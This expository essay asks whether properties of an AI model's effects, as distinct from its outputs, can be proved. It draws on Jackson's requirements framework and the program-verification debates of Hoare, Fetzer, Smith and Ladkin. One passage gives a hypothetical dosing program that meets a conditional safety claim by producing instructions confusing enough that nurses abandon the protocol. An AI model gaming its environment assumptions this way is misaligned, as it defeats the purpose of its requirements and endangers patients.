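# Properties of an AI model and properties of its effects in the world

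## Requirements on outputs and requirements on effects

The people who build, buy and regulate AI models place two sorts of requirement on them. Some concern the output. For example, it must be valid JSON (a common text format for data), a number in it must lie between 0 and 10, or a certain string must never appear. Others concern the output's effects in the world. For example, nobody should come to harm, or the model should not acquire money or computers that its task does not require. People in AI safety disagree about whether anyone can establish that a model meets the second sort of requirement by studying the model, and especially about whether anyone can prove it mathematically. Much of the dispute depends on a distinction that software engineers drew in the 1990s.

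In October 2026, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, while physicians review its work in three stages. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This is a requirement on output, and anyone who has the list can check a prescription against it. That check doesn't rule out harm to the patient, because a cream on the list can inflame the skin of someone allergic to it. The contract behind the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), treats harm separately from permission. It permits the service "solely as outlined in the Proposal", meaning the company's own plan and safety protocol, and it leaves a user who suffers physical harm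 free to seek a remedy under the laws that the state has not waived.

The *environment* of an AI model is the part of the world that it acts on and that acts on it, including people. The *interface* consists of the events and states that the two share: the model's input text, its output text, and any tool calls (requests to run other software, such as a search engine or a payment system). A *trace* is the complete sequence of states and events in one run of a system. For example, a trace of an acne prescription might begin with a patient's photographs and answers, continue with the prescription, and end three weeks later with clear skin or a rash. The photographs and the prescription are part of the interface, but the clear skin or rash is not.

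An *artifact property* is a property whose truth depends only on the program, such as "every output is valid JSON". An *effect property* is one whose truth depends on both the program and its environment, such as "no patient is overdosed".

All this assumes a line between the program and everything else, and people draw that line in different places. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The reviewers found no explanation of whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolds (the ordinary software around it). They also had to infer that the users would be the company's own employees. If the AI model is only the trained program, then its tools, its filters and the staff who type into it are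 all part of the environment, and a claim about the whole system covers more than the AI model.

### Jackson's account of requirements

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) starts from failures in which the hardware ran correctly and the software met its specification, but the result was not what anyone had intended. Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, attributed such failures to errors in the requirements: the developers had identified the wrong ones, expressed them obscurely, or reasoned from a faulty picture of the environment. In his account, requirements are conditions on the environment, not on the machine. The customer for a lift, for example, wants the car to come when somebody presses a button, and can state that wish in full without mentioning a computer. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with him, writes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that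 the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

A program takes part only in the events at its interface, but the customer usually cares about events beyond that interface. According to Jackson, a program can bring about those events by using the environment's own causal regularities.

His lift shows how. The control program cannot push the car, and it receives no direct reading of the car's position or speed. It can set the direction of a motor, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson lists four facts about the equipment:

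- If the motor goes on while its polarity is set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The "up-sensor" at a floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- If the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car halts after rising a further 8 inches.

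The program sets the polarity upwards, switches the motor on, waits until the up-sensor at the wanted floor comes on, and switches the motor off. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. With the motor off, the car coasts for 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, near enough for a passenger to step out. If worn brakes let the car coast for 14 inches, the same program issues the same three commands in the same order, but the car stops 5.75 inches above the floor.

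Jackson gives each ingredient a letter. The *requirement* R is the condition on the environment that people install the program to bring about, here that the car comes to the floor. The *environment assumption* E states what is true of the environment whatever the program does, here the facts about motor, shaft, sensor and coasting. The *specification* S is a condition on the interface alone, here the rule for switching the motor. The three stand in this relation:

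E, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means "allows one to deduce". If a program meets S and runs in an environment where E is true, then R will also be true.

Jackson calls this an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if E and S, then R" might be true because of some unwritten fact about lifts, so asserting it would add another claim about the environment. An entailment is stricter because R has to follow from the written E and S alone. The four facts above do not quite meet this standard. They establish that the sensor is on when the car is near the floor, but the deduction also requires that it be off when the car is elsewhere; otherwise the program might cut the motor a storey too early. Jackson presents his list as partial, and a complete proof would have to include the missing fact and meet other obligations, such as showing that the stated facts do not contradict one another.

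A programmer must be able to meet S without knowing anything about lifts. Jackson therefore allows only two kinds of rule. One requires the program to cause a certain event within a certain time whenever a condition holds, and the other requires it not to permit the event whenever the condition holds. The program must be able to evaluate the condition from the history of the interface, and it must control the event. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* distinguishes specifications from requirements by responsibility, since the machine must satisfy a specification alone but generally satisfies a requirement jointly with other parts of the world.

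Some requirements have no such specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but the buttons and sensors of an ordinary lift do not register who pressed which button or who got out, so no program, however capable, can guarantee it unless somebody changes the lift.

The scheme also separates verification from validation. *Verification* shows that a program or design meets its specification. *Validation* shows that a specification, or a description of the environment, fits the world and its intended purpose. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, also counts deducing R from E and S as verification, and observes that all verification could be automated if the statements were precise enough. Validation involves judging what the world is like, and competent people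 may disagree about that.

Easterbrook illustrates this with reverse thrust, which slows an airliner on the runway and is very dangerous in the air. The requirement R is that reverse thrust be available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense whether the aircraft is on the runway, so the specification S makes reverse thrust available if and only if sensors on the wheels send pulses. R follows from S if we assume that the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The proof is valid, but the second assumption is false on a wet runway.

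Lufthansa flight 2904 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. According to Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, its software treated the aircraft as on the ground if each landing gear bore at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. For several seconds after touchdown, neither condition was met, because the wheels were aquaplaning and the wind kept the weight off one side. The software blocked reverse thrust as specified, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Kästner thinks the lesson also applies to software with machine-learned parts. He argues that engineers spend most of their effort on programs that deviate from their specifications, although wrong assumptions are the more pressing problem in almost every discussion of safety.

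### One AI model in two environments

The central argument is the same as in the example of the lift with worn brakes. Suppose that an AI model satisfies requirement R in one environment and violates it in another. Every number inside the model is the same in both environments, so any property that depends on the model alone must also be the same in both. Whether R is satisfied differs between them, so R is a property of the model and its environment together.

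Suppose a program calculates doses of a drug and always outputs a number between 0 and 10 mg. A programmer may be able to prove that bound, for instance because the last line of code reduces any larger dose to 10 mg. Two patients have identical charts, but one tolerates any dose up to 10 mg, while the other has an undiscovered condition and cannot tolerate 5 mg. The program outputs 5 mg for each, which is within the bound both times, but the first patient gets better and the second is harmed.

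In Jackson's notation, let S be the bound and let R be "the patient receives no dose that he or she cannot tolerate". If E is "the patient tolerates any dose up to 10 mg", then R follows from E and S. If the program stays the same but E is "the patient tolerates only doses below 5 mg", then R no longer follows, because S allows doses from 5 to 10 mg.

S improves if the program receives the patient's highest safe dose as an input and must never exceed it. R follows from this new S if we also assume that the recorded figure is correct for the patient and that the nurse gives the dose only once. But the difficulty returns when two patients have the same record and different kidney function. A program's outputs (or their probabilities, if it makes random choices) can differ between two environments only if its inputs differ. So if two environments provide the same inputs but call for different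 outputs, no program can do right in both. An AI model that asks questions, orders tests and reads the results leaves fewer such pairs than a simple calculator. To eliminate them all, its inputs would have to include every fact that bears on harm.

Effects also depend on the environment outside medicine. Easterbrook describes a security system that unlocks a door for anyone who enters a valid password. It may keep unauthorised people out of an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them private, but fail in a care home, where residents forget theirs and share them. Whether a command acquires resources also depends on the environment. A command to rent a hundred servers works if the account has a credit card on file, but the same command rents nothing in a test with a dummy account. Conditions can also change from day to day in the same place. Van Lamsweerde gives the example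 of a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so the controller may release the handbrake when the driver doesn't want to leave.

Ordinary speech treats effects as properties of things, as in "arsenic is poisonous" or "glass is fragile", but the meanings of these words include an environment. "Poisonous" means harmful to creatures like us at doses we might take, and "fragile" means liable to break under the sort of knock that glasses get. People can leave the environment unstated because they all have roughly the same one in mind. "This AI model is safe" also assumes an environment, but people may have different ones in mind, since someone might run the model in a hospital, a bank or a teenager's bedroom.

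### Every environment in a class

An obvious way to remove the dependence on the environment is to require that the AI model satisfy R in every environment belonging to some class C. Once C is fixed, whether the AI model meets this requirement depends only on the AI model, and moving it from one hospital to another cannot change the result. Satisfying R throughout C is therefore an artifact property by the definition above, and a proof of it would be a proof about the AI model.

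The drawback is that C is now part of the property. In the dosing example, suppose again that all the patients have identical charts. If C contains only patients who tolerate 10 mg, every program that respects the bound passes. If C also contains the patient who cannot tolerate 5 mg, only programs that stay below that patient's limit pass. If it also contains a patient who tolerates none of the drug, a program passes only if it always outputs 0, and then it treats nobody. If C also contains a ward where the staff take a 0 for a missing entry and give a standard 20 mg instead, no program passes, even though each environment has some program that would be safe there. A program that outputs 3 mg does no harm on that ward if its patients tolerate that much, and a program that outputs 0 does no harm to the patient who tolerates nothing.

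If C contains even one environment that turns any output into harm, every AI model fails. An example is a hospital ward where someone will overdose the patient whatever appears on the screen. Even an AI model that outputs nothing fails there. No AI model can meet the standard "safe in every possible environment", so failing it gives no information about the model.

A requirement on outputs can reasonably apply in all environments. "Every output is valid JSON", for example, covers every input that any environment could supply. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) defines satisfaction this way for programs that keep exchanging signals with their surroundings. A program meets its specification if, for every infinite sequence of inputs, the resulting trace of inputs and outputs at each step is permitted. This demand is reasonable for a rule about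 output format because the environment supplies the inputs but has no part in the formatting, so the rule doesn't need to be limited to a class of environments. The same demand can become impossible to meet when a rule also depends on what the environment does.

Their paper studies this problem in synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications. A specification is called *unrealizable* if no program can meet it for every input sequence. Their example, simplified from a real hardware design, has two input signals, "request" and "cancel", and one output signal, "grant". The first rule is that every request leads to a grant at some later step. The second is that no grant may come in the step right after a cancel or a grant. If cancel comes at every step, the second rule forbids any grant after the first step, so no program can meet the first rule once a request arrives.

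The remedy is to add an assumption ψ about the environment and require only "if ψ, then the original specification". Assuming that cancel never comes is sufficient, but a program built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. A weaker assumption is also sufficient, namely that after each request cancel is off at least once, counting from the next step. If the step of the request itself also counts, the assumption is too weak, at least for a program that must produce each output before it reads the input of the same step. Chatterjee and colleagues look for the weakest sufficient assumption, the one that excludes as little as possible, and show that in some cases there is no unique one. It can be proved that a given ψ is sufficient, but the mathematics does not always determine which environments to exclude, and then a person has to decide.

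*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) discusses weakening what the system guarantees as an alternative to strengthening the assumptions. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) discusses work that makes an impossible specification achievable by limiting the number of states the environment may have. Each remedy would change what is claimed about the dosing program. Strengthening the assumptions would mean excluding the ward that misreads zeros, weakening the guarantee would mean promising less than "no overdose", and limiting the environment would mean assuming that the hospital can go wrong only in simple ways.

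An environment assumption E is equivalent to a class of environments C, the set of environments for which E is true. E, S ⊢ R means that every program meeting S satisfies R in every environment in C. Surveys of AI safety usually mention this condition only briefly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and for a requirement on effects those assumptions must include a description of the world. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) adds that, for robots and self-driving vehicles, mismatches between the assumed environment and the real one often break such guarantees in deployment.

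A program can make a claim of the form "if the environment behaves, then R" true by causing the environment to misbehave. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives a small example. The program must answer every request with a grant at the next step, on the assumption that requests keep coming forever but none is repeated before a grant. A program that never grants anything meets this specification. Without grants, requests cannot keep coming without being repeated, so the assumption fails and the specification is met even though no request is answered. In the same way, a dosing program could satisfy "if the nurses follow the protocol, nobody is overdosed" by producing instructions so confusing that the nurses give up on the protocol.

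Jackson's definition rules this out in theory, because E has to be true whatever the program does. That is easy to accept for the coasting distance of a lift, but harder for how people behave. Jackson warns that a new system can change human habits in ways that are very hard to predict, and that E must describe the environment as it will be with the system running. Kästner gives the example of a smartwatch that detects falls and calls for help, on the assumption that its owner always wears it. After a few false alarms that unnecessarily call a carer or an ambulance, the owner may start taking it off to do the gardening.

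## The view that a proof about a program says nothing about the world

Between 1979 and 1990, computer scientists and philosophers argued, often angrily, about whether a mathematical proof about a program gives anyone good reason to trust the program in use. The sceptics had different reasons for doubt. Some thought that nobody would ever read the proofs closely enough to find the mistakes. Others pointed out that a computer is a physical object, which may not do what the program text prescribes. Others thought that the programmers' description of the world might be wrong. These are separate problems, and a person could think that one hardly matters and another is fatal, but people in the debate often argued as if they were a single question.

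Hoare made the claim at issue in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He argued that programming is an exact science because anyone can in principle deduce from a program's text alone its properties and the consequences of running it "in any given environment".

Hoare, a British computer scientist, gave rules for such deductions. Each theorem consists of a condition that is true before the program starts, the program itself, and a condition that will be true if and when the program finishes. His example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, through repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Dividing 17 by 5 takes r from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q goes from 0 to 3.

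To show that this works for other numbers, Hoare uses an equation, x = r + y × q, that stays true throughout. It is true at the start, when r equals x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop lowers r by y and raises y × q by y, so the equation is still true afterwards. When the loop stops, r is less than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

The theorem covers only runs that finish. If y is 0, the program goes on subtracting 0 forever, and the theorem is still true. Hoare acknowledges this limitation and adds two more conditions. The machine's arithmetic has to satisfy the axioms used in the proof, and machines differ in what they do when a number grows too large to store. The user's intentions also have to be expressible as statements about the values of variables. Given proofs that the program, the compiler (which translates program text into machine instructions) and the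 circuit design are correct, Hoare writes, confidence in the results is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". That seems fair for division, where the quotient the user wants is the value of a variable. But a safe landing is not the value of a variable, and Hoare lists a crashed aeroplane and a world war among the possible consequences of programming errors.

### Proofs that nobody reads

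Supporters of program verification hoped to give programmers the kind of certainty that mathematicians have. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians don't get their certainty from proofs alone. They come to believe a theorem after it has survived examination and use by other mathematicians. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who like it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs.

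Many theorems do not survive scrutiny. Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists produced proofs of contradictory results, then exchanged them, but neither group could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result.

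De Millo and colleagues thought this would never happen to a proof about a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of program and receives 20,000 lines of verification, a long chain of shallow steps with no idea worth telling a friend. Nobody would read it, so nobody would find its errors. A body of shared results couldn't grow around it either, because changing one line of a program might require a completely new verification. They considered fully automatic verifiers "out of the question", and predicted that if somebody built one, it would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a program of realistic size.

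Later developments have contradicted them on this point. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, roughly estimated that faster computers and better algorithms had together made proof tools a trillion times more powerful in forty years. Programmers have also built a verified system that does real work, which De Millo and colleagues said did not exist. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose functions all have proofs.

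De Millo and colleagues were right that few people read such proofs. Ladkin, in the mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019), agrees with them that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but sees little reason to worry, since a program can check each step mechanically against the rules. The checking program may be wrong too, and checking it with another program starts an infinite regress. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a practical answer to this objection in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). A single verifier serves many proofs, so it is worth putting a lot of effort into verifying it. He admitted that this isn't conclusive, but thought a verifier's bugs were unlikely to be the kind that would make it accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

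The machine check and the social process can also be combined. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that the proof checker Lean had certified an AI system's proof of a long-open conjecture about quantum computing, and that human experts had then gone through the proof and understood it.

So people who are willing to have their proofs checked by machine now have little reason to doubt them, but they still have to read the statement of the theorem. That is easy for division, but harder for a payroll program at the French national railway that, according to De Millo and colleagues, had to apply more than 3,000 pay rates.

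De Millo and colleagues also worry about what people do once they believe a proof. Designers who are sure that a structure is right tend to remove the safeguards they added when they were unsure, so when the structure does fail, it fails badly. De Millo and colleagues call this the Titanic effect. They cite the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who wrote that they had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. Better proof checkers don't fix this problem and if anything make it worse, because a more reliable proof makes people more tempted to go without a backup against everything the proof leaves out.

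### Program text and running machines

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, accepted the sceptical conclusion but rejected the argument about social processes. In *Program verification* (1988), he objected that the word "program" covers two things. An algorithm, such as division by repeated subtraction, is a logical structure, and people can prove theorems about it. A program running on a computer is a physical thing that causes other physical events. People learn about causes from experience, which never gives certainty. Hoare's proof shows that dividing 17 by 5 through repeated subtraction gives 3 remainder 2, but a chip with a damaged circuit may still produce a different result. Fetzer therefore concluded that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing how programs will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

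Ten computer scientists called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and they pointed to a technical literature that carefully set out the limits of proof. They also complained that he had ignored work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that his target was a straw man "only if Hoare's position is that of a straw man". He added that a real compiler or circuit is as much a physical thing as a running program, so verifying it as well does not remove the uncertainty.

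Hoare's paper gives some support to both sides. Hoare opens by claiming that the consequences of executing a program can be proved, the claim Fetzer attacked. Later he makes this conditional on the hardware and allows that the electronics may fail. An accidental omission made the disagreement worse. Fetzer quoted the opening sentence without the words "in any given environment", and the Stanford logician Jon Barwise copied the shortened version into an article of his own. After the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed this out, Barwise replied that the missing words didn't settle anything, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer was right that proof is impossible if Hoare meant the physical surroundings. If Hoare meant the description, proof is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate.

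That reply comes from the main argument of Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the most successful attempt at the time to settle the dispute. Barwise argues that both sides commit the "Fallacy of Identification", which is mistaking a mathematical description of a thing for the thing itself. A theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical description of a computer. It applies to a physical computer if the description fits, and nobody can prove mathematically that it fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still calculate loads even though bridges are physical. Barwise thinks descriptions of computers fit better than most, since people design computers and know how they work. He reports that other critics of Fetzer used the example of a single logic gate. They argued that the difference between a physical AND gate and the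 function it is supposed to compute is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies any relation between the two might as well deny that physics is possible.

Ladkin has two replies to Fetzer that need no view about physics. One, from another post in the same discussion, is a counterexample. If a program's specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This refutes the literal claim that such a proof is "impossible", though a specification that excludes nothing is no use to a customer.

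The other reply is more practical. Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), suggests weakening the specification from "the system does P" to "the hardware has failed or the system does P". A broken chip can't make the weaker statement false. If P fails while the weaker statement remains true, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer, not a programmer. In Jackson's entailment, this makes working hardware one more environment assumption.

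Reiner Hähnle, a computer scientist at Darmstadt, argues in *Program and Code* (2022) that this assumption seldom fails. He writes that compiling and loading introduce very few errors, and that memory and communication links have their own means of correcting errors. He sees more difficulty in deciding what the program text means. For example, a short Java program meant to add 1 to any whole number gives the wrong answer for 2,147,483,647. Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, and this is the largest that fits, so the output is −2,147,483,648. Anyone proving a theorem about this program has to choose between ordinary arithmetic, which is simpler but false for that input, and the machine's arithmetic, which is accurate but can make proofs much harder. Hähnle says that most verification tools offer ordinary arithmetic as an option, and that the right choice depends on what the program is for.

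Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who has spent much of his career on proof software, thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against people who would abandon testing altogether. The developers of seL4 still test code that the proof takes for granted, configurations that no proof covers, and speed and timing. They also test the verified code to check that its interface is what they intended. For other products, Paulson suggests tests for overheating and for attacks that lower the supply voltage. He says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code, and mentions researchers who found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler.

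By February 1990 Fetzer himself was defending a fairly mild position. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he denied that formal proofs could provide an absolute guarantee of performance, but had "no doubt" that they should be one of several methods for assessing reliability. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him, said he could find almost nothing in it to disagree with. There is always some gap between what a program's text specifies and what the machine does, since any chip can fail, but for most purposes the gap has become small, and engineers know how to estimate it.

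### Descriptions and the world

Three years before Fetzer's article, Brian Cantwell Smith raised another objection, which would hold even if every proof were correct and no chip ever failed. Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, presented *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in Budapest, and began by describing a false alarm.

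On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were flying towards the United States. Officers held an informal conference and concluded that an attack was very unlikely, because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody launched a counter-attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

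Smith says a proof of correctness would not have helped, and explains why with a diagram of three boxes in a row. The computer with its program is on the left and the world is on the right. Between them is what he calls the "model", the simplified picture of the world on which the designers based the program. (*Environment model* is a clearer name today, when "model" often means a trained program. Strictly, an environment model is a formal description of how the environment behaves, for use as a premise in a proof or a simulation.) A proof of correctness concerns the relation between the program and the model, for which logicians have a precise theory. Smith's main point is that nobody has a theory of the relation between the model and the world, and that this is where systems commonly fail.

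To put the moonrise in Jackson's terms, suppose for simplicity that the requirement R is to raise the alarm only if missiles are coming, and the specification S is to raise it only if the radar receives echoes of a certain pattern. R follows from S given the environment assumption E, that only missiles return such echoes. A program that met S perfectly could still violate R, because E was false whenever the moon rose in front of the radar.

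Smith argues that an environment model has to leave things out, because a description that included everything would be useless. Designers of a program that administers drugs might represent absorption by a number proportional to the patient's weight, and ignore the patient's taste in music. But the program acts on the whole patient, including whatever the designers ignored. Smith also gives examples from traffic lights. Cyclists have trouble with lights triggered by metal detectors under the road, because a bicycle contains too little iron. He once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because the timing assumed faster vehicles.

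Smith also objects to the word "correct". To prove a program correct, people write a specification, which states what the result should be, and a program, which states how to get it. They then show that anything obeying the program satisfies the specification. This establishes that the two descriptions agree. Smith proposes to call this agreement "relative consistency" and to drop the word "correctness".

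He illustrates the difference with a program for factoring. The specification says that, given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. It will always return 1 and C, and the proof is valid. The programmer wanted a nontrivial factorization but did not specify one. A new specification requires that neither A nor B be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets it. Factoring is pure mathematics, so this mismatch between the specification and what the programmer wanted arises even before the outside world is involved.

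De Millo and colleagues had already noticed that somebody has to make this same step from informal wishes to a formal program, and that no formal proof can cover it. They also argued that agreement between program and specification is good evidence only if people arrived at the two independently. In practice, as Smith also observes, programmers change each to fit the other until they match, and a mistake common to both will survive. Smith still thinks proofs are worth attempting, because trying to construct one forces people to state their assumptions completely, and they often discover bugs of the 1-and-14 kind as they do so.

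The difficulty gets worse with physical things, as Smith shows with an imagined contract for refrigerators. The buyer might specify an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, no more than 200 watts of power, a manufacturing cost below 100 dollars and a volume of half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet all of these terms with a chilled plastic bag, or with a machine that hurls objects at anyone who opens the door. The specification is also too strict. If a customer puts a working toaster inside, turns the refrigerator upside down or unplugs it, the temperature will leave the permitted range and the supplier will have failed to meet the contract, though nearly everyone would blame the customer. To account for this in the contract, the buyer would have to describe proper use as well as the refrigerator, which means describing part of the world. People who sign ordinary contracts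 rely on common sense for the rest.

Smith argues that a simulation tests only the left-hand side of his diagram, because its designers also work from a model of the environment. If the people who design the warning system don't think of the moon, and they also design the simulator, the simulation will leave out the moon too. Testing the right-hand side requires using the system in the real setting, with room to recover from failure. Smith hoped that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s, would never have a real test. It was expected to need at least ten million lines of program, at a time when people could verify only a few hundred.

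Simulations can themselves cause false alarms. In another case that Smith describes, an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that, by chance, then replaced the main machine. For some tense moments, people mistook the simulated attack for a real one.

Smith also points out that human behaviour is hard to describe formally, so designers who want a proof have an incentive to specify the system relative to what its operators do. This pushes them towards specifying internal actions, for example that the system "will raise this line level 3 volts", and away from what they care about, which is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real. The statement about voltage is much easier to prove because it leaves out the attack. So the easier a proof looks, the more reason there is to check whether the theorem still covers anything people wanted.

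### Replies to Smith

Ladkin's 1996 paper replies directly to Smith. Ladkin grants that Smith is right about some systems, including drug dispensers and missile warning, but denies that the argument applies to all. He says Smith confuses two ways of describing the world. One is to build a facsimile, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel, which resembles the original in some ways and differs in others. The other is to abstract, as when somebody looks at a bowl of oranges and says there are five. That statement is exactly true, and the speaker isn't using a substitute for the oranges. Smith wrote that every act of abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. Ladkin answers that "my jacket is red" is no less true because it omits the jacket's size and buttons.

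This seems right but incomplete, because proofs of effects usually require premises about what is absent as well as what is present. Deducing that an echo came from a missile requires the premise that only missiles return such echoes, which is false because the moon returns them too. The proposition that missiles return such echoes is true, but it is too weak to support the deduction. A harmless omission in a description of a jacket can therefore become an error when somebody uses the description to rule things out.

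Ladkin also adapts Bishop Berkeley's objection to John Locke. Locke held, on the usual reading, that people perceive only ideas in their minds, and that objects cause these ideas. Berkeley objected that people could then never find out whether their ideas resemble the objects. Ladkin argues that designers who had access only to facsimiles could likewise never tell whether a facsimile was any good. Since they evidently can tell, at least sometimes, they must have some direct access to the world. So it should be possible, at least in some cases, to describe the world directly in the specification and do without the facsimile.

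The argument shows that people can compare descriptions with the world, but not that they can do so by proof. An engineer finds out how far a lift coasts by measuring it, and the measurement shows how the brakes she tested behaved that day. Smith could accept this, since he says that people learn how good their picture of the world is by acting on it.

Ladkin answers Smith's point about human behaviour by recommending a conditional specification, which states that if operators follow their own specification, the system and its surroundings will satisfy certain conditions. He reports that parts of the flight crew's operating manual for the Airbus A320 have such a formal specification. This is as rigorous as anything else in logic. Ladkin admits that it may be "trickier" to guarantee that operators will always behave as specified, but says that this has nothing to do with logical rigour. He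 is right, but Smith's objection is about that guarantee, because passengers depend on what the crew actually does.

Smith and Ladkin disagree less than their tone suggests. The complete systems that Ladkin thinks people can prove correct, barring hardware failure, mostly have mathematical requirements, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, and these are artifact properties. He refutes Smith's universal claim, but only with cases in which nobody could be harmed.

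McCarthy described the situation more clearly than either of them. He borrowed a distinction from the philosophy of language between commanding somebody to do something and getting them to do it. His example is a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It can detect requests to land, whether the runway is clear, whether one aircraft is too close to the one ahead, and whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can tell pilots to land, to follow another aircraft or to slow down. An "illocutionary" specification relates these inputs to these outputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The "perlocutionary" specification is that the aircraft land safely. McCarthy notes that proving this also requires assuming that the sensors and radio work, that the pilots obey, that the aircraft function properly, and that no aircraft nearby is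 outside the system.

These are roughly specifications and requirements in Jackson's sense, and they correspond to artifact and effect properties. Unlike Smith, McCarthy was optimistic that people could prove the perlocutionary specification as well, given a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. He thought such a proof would have the same standing as any other piece of applied mathematics. He predicted that discussions that ignored the distinction would end in confusion. In *Elephant 2000* (McCarthy 1990), he gave the specifications about the world the plainer name of "accomplishment" specifications.

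Barwise was more doubtful about such theories. He distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which requires a reliable description of the users and surroundings as well as the machine. A good description of a user might have to cover her beliefs about the program, what she is likely to want, and whether she can handle a mouse. Compared with that, he wrote, describing the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake". He thought that many of the "bugs" in released programs were situations or uses the designers had not anticipated.

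An exchange that followed Fetzer's message of February 1990 shows how easily a careful programmer can prove the wrong thing. Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, recalled that an X-ray machine had killed people by emitting too much power. He wrote that he would have found the one subroutine that turned on the power and made it reject any amount above a fixed limit, and would then "KNOW" that the program could never request a fatal amount. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories of the letter against Fetzer, had been an expert witness in two lawsuits about the machine, the Therac-25. She replied that it had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the patient's dose. She blamed poor programming, so a proof of a suitable property might have exposed the fault. But Johnson's limit on the beam would have been the wrong property,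 because the dose depended on where the filter was. The program could have kept to the limit every time while patients still received far too much radiation. Leveson, like Smith, came to regard safety as a matter of the whole system in use.

The gap between descriptions and the world has narrowed much less than the other two. Hoare wrote in 2009 that his "basic mistake" had been to set up proof in opposition to testing, and that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". Paulson says much the same about theorems in physics. They concern mathematical descriptions of the world, which people must keep checking against observation. He thinks such descriptions can be extremely good, and Newton's laws are good enough to land people on the moon.

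Progress on the other gaps has not carried over to this one because descriptions of the world are often harder to reuse than proof checkers or processors. Once people trust a proof checker, they can use it for every later proof, and a processor that works well for one program will probably work well for the next. Some descriptions of the world, such as the laws of motion, carry over in the same way. But a description of how nurses on a particular ward read a screen, or of which aircraft use a particular airport, applies only to that place, and only until somebody there changes what they do.

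## The view that effects can be proved from a stated description of the world

People who favour proofs about effects can accept most of what Smith said about descriptions of the world. But they point out that every other way of judging safety also relies on such a description, usually an unwritten one.

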